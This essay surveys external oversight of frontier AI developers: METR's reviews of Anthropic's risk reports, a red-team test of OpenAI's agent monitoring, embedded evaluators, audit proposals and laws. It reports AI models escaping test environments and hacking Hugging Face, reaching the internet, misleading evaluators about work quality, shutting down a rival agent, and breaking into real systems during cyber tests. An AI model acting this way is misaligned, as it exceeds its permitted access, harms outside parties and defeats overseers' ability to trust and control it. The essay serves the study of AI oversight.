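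There is some evidence that OpenAI's monitoring works. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI knew about this attack when it expanded the system, so a new incident in September is a better test. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

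*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, explains that Anthropic's senior executives, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, each have a chance to veto large advances in capability. All three are part of Anthropic's own governance, and the company can change its Responsible Scaling Policy at any time. The policy commits Anthropic to a risk report every three to six months and to "work towards a practice of" public external review.

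### What METR learned from Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In controlled tests, Mythos 5 had behaved in ways that could mislead evaluators about the quality of its work and had shut down a competing AI agent. Claude, Anthropic's own AI, reviewed the risk assessment, and the report includes that review.

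Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but it based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The same reasoning may not apply to more capable models. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

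After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report, METR thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could warn the public about this but couldn't show them the examples. METR also knew only what Anthropic had chosen to write down. It did not interview engineers or search Anthropic's logs for this review, so it too could have been overconfident in the monitoring because of evidence it hadn't seen.

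Sometimes the developer doesn't know what its own records contain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The search, which relied on AI agents, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed the omission while gathering material that the evaluator METR had requested, before METR had read anything, and found a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

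METR's next review of the same report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research itself. METR saw much more this time, including a private version of the report and extensive other data. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold in July. The two reviews covered different risks, so better access may not explain the sharper disagreement.

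thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses the longer study that METR published on this topic. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk, including an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the process down. The public therefore knows what METR concluded but not all of the reasons.

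### What evaluators learned inside OpenAI

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a test that ran from 21 July to 11 August. Rein and Kaufman set out to find how much of its internal agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could disable or undermine the monitoring. One of them works for METR and the other for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. They could read OpenAI's code, internal documents and monitor settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

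The evaluators found several weaknesses, and at the start of the exercise OpenAI was not monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs. It now monitors every frontier run and evaluation, according to Business Today. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

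OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose whether it had redacted anything.

| METR's work | What the evaluators saw | What they could tell the public about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, misalignment | The internal risk report | That Anthropic made none |
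| OpenAI, monitoring | Code, documents, monitor settings and about a dozen staff | Nothing |
| Anthropic, AI research | The internal risk report and extensive other data | Whether there were any, and whether they affected the findings |

Readers can learn much more from a published review when evaluators have the right to disclose redactions. Suppose one review in five contains an alarming finding, which the company always redacts, and the company also redacts parts of a quarter of the harmless reviews to protect trade secrets. If evaluators can't mention redactions, readers can't tell which reviews were redacted and should put the chance of an alarming finding in any of them at 20 per cent. If evaluators can mention redactions, a review without them is certainly harmless, and one with them has a 50 per cent chance of hiding an alarming finding.

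If the company redacts every review, readers learn nothing from seeing that a review was redacted. They then need to know whether the redactions affected the evaluator's conclusions, which METR could disclose in its later review of Anthropic.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

After the Hugging Face incident, both companies promised to let independent evaluators work inside them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that these evaluators would have "employee-like access". *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that the leaders of the major laboratories also signed an accord at the White House that commits them to independent external auditors.

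The four organisations that OpenAI engaged in November have less access than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for one of them, a nonprofit research laboratory that will spend six weeks studying OpenAI's own alignment tests:

- OpenAI approves the staff whom Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.
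- Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides devices and a workspace.
- Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.
- The board's Safety and Security Committee receives the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes directly to it.

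The last of these terms gives the committee, which has no known staff of its own, information that doesn't pass through OpenAI's management. But the public won't see any results about the internal models, which may be the most capable ones.

The other three agreements differ. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run, according to thezvi. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to auditing.

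In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can tell assessors what the assessors are missing. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

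Auditors with wider access also need enough time to use it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

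Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Anthropic says Accenture's access will be comparable to an employee's. But the two companies already run a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Like a rating agency paid by the borrower, Accenture has a commercial reason to be lenient, and if it upsets Anthropic it could lose far more than an audit fee. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would pay their own costs.

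### A proposal for regular audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing one-off agreements of this kind with regular audits by private firms and nonprofits. A lead auditor would bring in subcontractors with other skills, as the lead supplier does in Mookherjee's models. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because an audit of a single model can be correct and still mislead. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a company's main product is safe but not examine a riskier model that staff use internally.

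The proposal defines four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit can tell them.

| Level | Length | What the auditors can examine | When it is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, plus some internal information about it | Now |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Key systems, training logs, safety cases, records of decisions and staff in several departments | 2026, with investment |
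| 3. High | Several years | Every model in full, and any area of concern | Not yet |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Enough to detect an active attempt to deceive them | Not yet |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors at these two levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. Transluce's pilot seems to fall between the two levels. It includes safety case documents and training transcripts, which belong to level 2, but lasts only six weeks and covers part of OpenAI's work.

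The proposal is less definite about who should pay. It calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties, for standard terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and for a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. It also urges work on payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees company accounts, would set standards with government approval and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably carry out such audits.

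Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk of auditing. An accountant can check a company's accounts against settled rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies don't make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could verify, and training may have taught models to do well on the tests. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, would therefore like more of the evidence to be public, so that the field does not have to rely on judgements it can't inspect.

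Brundage and colleagues in effect reply that companies have good reasons to keep some of this evidence secret, and that outsiders would need expert help to interpret it. The two positions are compatible for much of the evidence. A company could publish its test methods and results so that other researchers could improve the methods, while auditors examined its code and security arrangements in private. But where methods are unsettled, a secret audit gives the public only an expert's opinion rather than verification.

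### Licensed verifiers and government testers

Fathom, a US nonprofit, wants governments to license private *independent verification organisations*. The government would define the results it wants, such as a low risk of catastrophic misuse, and the verifiers would decide how to test for them. A developer could volunteer for certification in return for some protection in lawsuits. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, proposed a version of this.

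Licensing lets several verifiers try different methods, and the government needs fewer experts than if it ran the tests itself. But developers that choose their own verifier can pick a lenient one. Legal protection makes this problem worse because it makes a certificate more valuable, which increases the bribe a developer would pay for one. The scheme therefore depends on whether the government can recognise a careless verifier and withdraw its licence before an accident happens.

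Government institutes already test some models themselves. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. Its experts first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then combined them with another kind of attack, and the combination worked about half the time. Public bodies can therefore have the skill to test frontier models, at least for security.

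Testers, both public and private, can also cause harm. In 2026, AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with its usual safeguards off and its internet access on, which was then AISI's standard practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI published a report on the incident and no longer enables internet access as standard. Four similar incidents at Anthropic happened in tests that a private partner had built.

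### Where the law puts the decision

The EU has given a public body the most authority. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and they can show they comply by following a voluntary 2025 code of practice. The code leaves the initial decision to the developer but normally requires it to involve independent external evaluators, with exceptions such as when it can't find a qualified one. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and, as a last resort, order the model off the market.

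California lets AI developers decide whether to hire an outside auditor. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. These companies must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the state can fine them for breaking their own framework. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar.

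OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the California law and the EU rules. It applies to models OpenAI has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally. This leaves a gap, because much of the recent trouble began with internal models, including the agents that hacked Hugging Face.

A state can also sue an AI company. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it would not show an invited evaluator, but only after something has gone wrong.

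Proposals in Congress have ranged from compulsory government testing to a system much closer to the present one. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would bar companies from deploying advanced AI unless they take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

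That would be hard to prove with the evidence evaluators now produce. METR questioned Anthropic's risk report because the methods might miss a danger, not because METR had found one. Under the leaked draft, even a very worrying finding of this kind would probably not stop a release. Under a law that made the developer prove its model safe, weak methods would count against release.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, the main bill then before Congress. Because it would override a large part of state law, he doubts that it would be better than no federal law. Nathan Calvin, another critic, argued that it set an enormously high bar for blocking a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the draft better. He pointed out that he had called in June for the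 government to have the power to block releases, and that Anthropic had supported SB 53 and argued for a stronger version of it. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the wording on state laws.

Around the start of December, OpenAI proposed requiring companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI would base these levels partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and OpenAI calculates its own with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. It is therefore an incomplete contract, and the developer itself would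 measure when it applies.

### Private evaluators or a public body

Private evaluators have more experience with these companies. METR published six reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and monitoring between October 2025 and November 2026, and has also worked at OpenAI. It secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, so good evaluators don't necessarily need a developer's money. According to the study of nine auditing regimes, a US public body might need hundreds of staff to do such work. Developers may also be more open with a private evaluator than with a government that could use what it learns to sue them.

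But a private evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Even if it takes no money, it loses its access and much of its influence if they stop inviting it. A public body with legal powers doesn't need an invitation, but it can have other interests. Business Today mentions that the US government has expanded its purchases from Anthropic even though the Pentagon has blacklisted the company. An agency that evaluates AI for such a government may face pressure to treat a company better or worse than the evidence justifies.

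The need for secrecy also favours a public body, though less clearly. The Straits Times reports that AI companies fear evaluators will take what they learn to rivals. A government can impose heavier penalties for leaks than a contract can, and it can bar its staff from later jobs with competitors. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August 2026, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Governments are targets too, and a public body holding every leading developer's secrets would be particularly attractive to attackers.

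The strongest argument for a public body is that it can have the authority to stop a release. Suppose private evaluators find 80 per cent of serious flaws, but the developer acts on only half of what they report, so they prevent 40 per cent of the flawed releases. A less skilled public body that finds 60 per cent and blocks the release each time prevents 60 per cent. If the private evaluators reported to the public body, that body could prevent 80 per cent. These figures are invented, and they leave out the safe releases that the body would block by mistake.

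To combine the two this way, evaluators would need the right to give confidential findings to a government. Brundage and colleagues suggest that regulators should receive the full audit report in some cases. Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, the full findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
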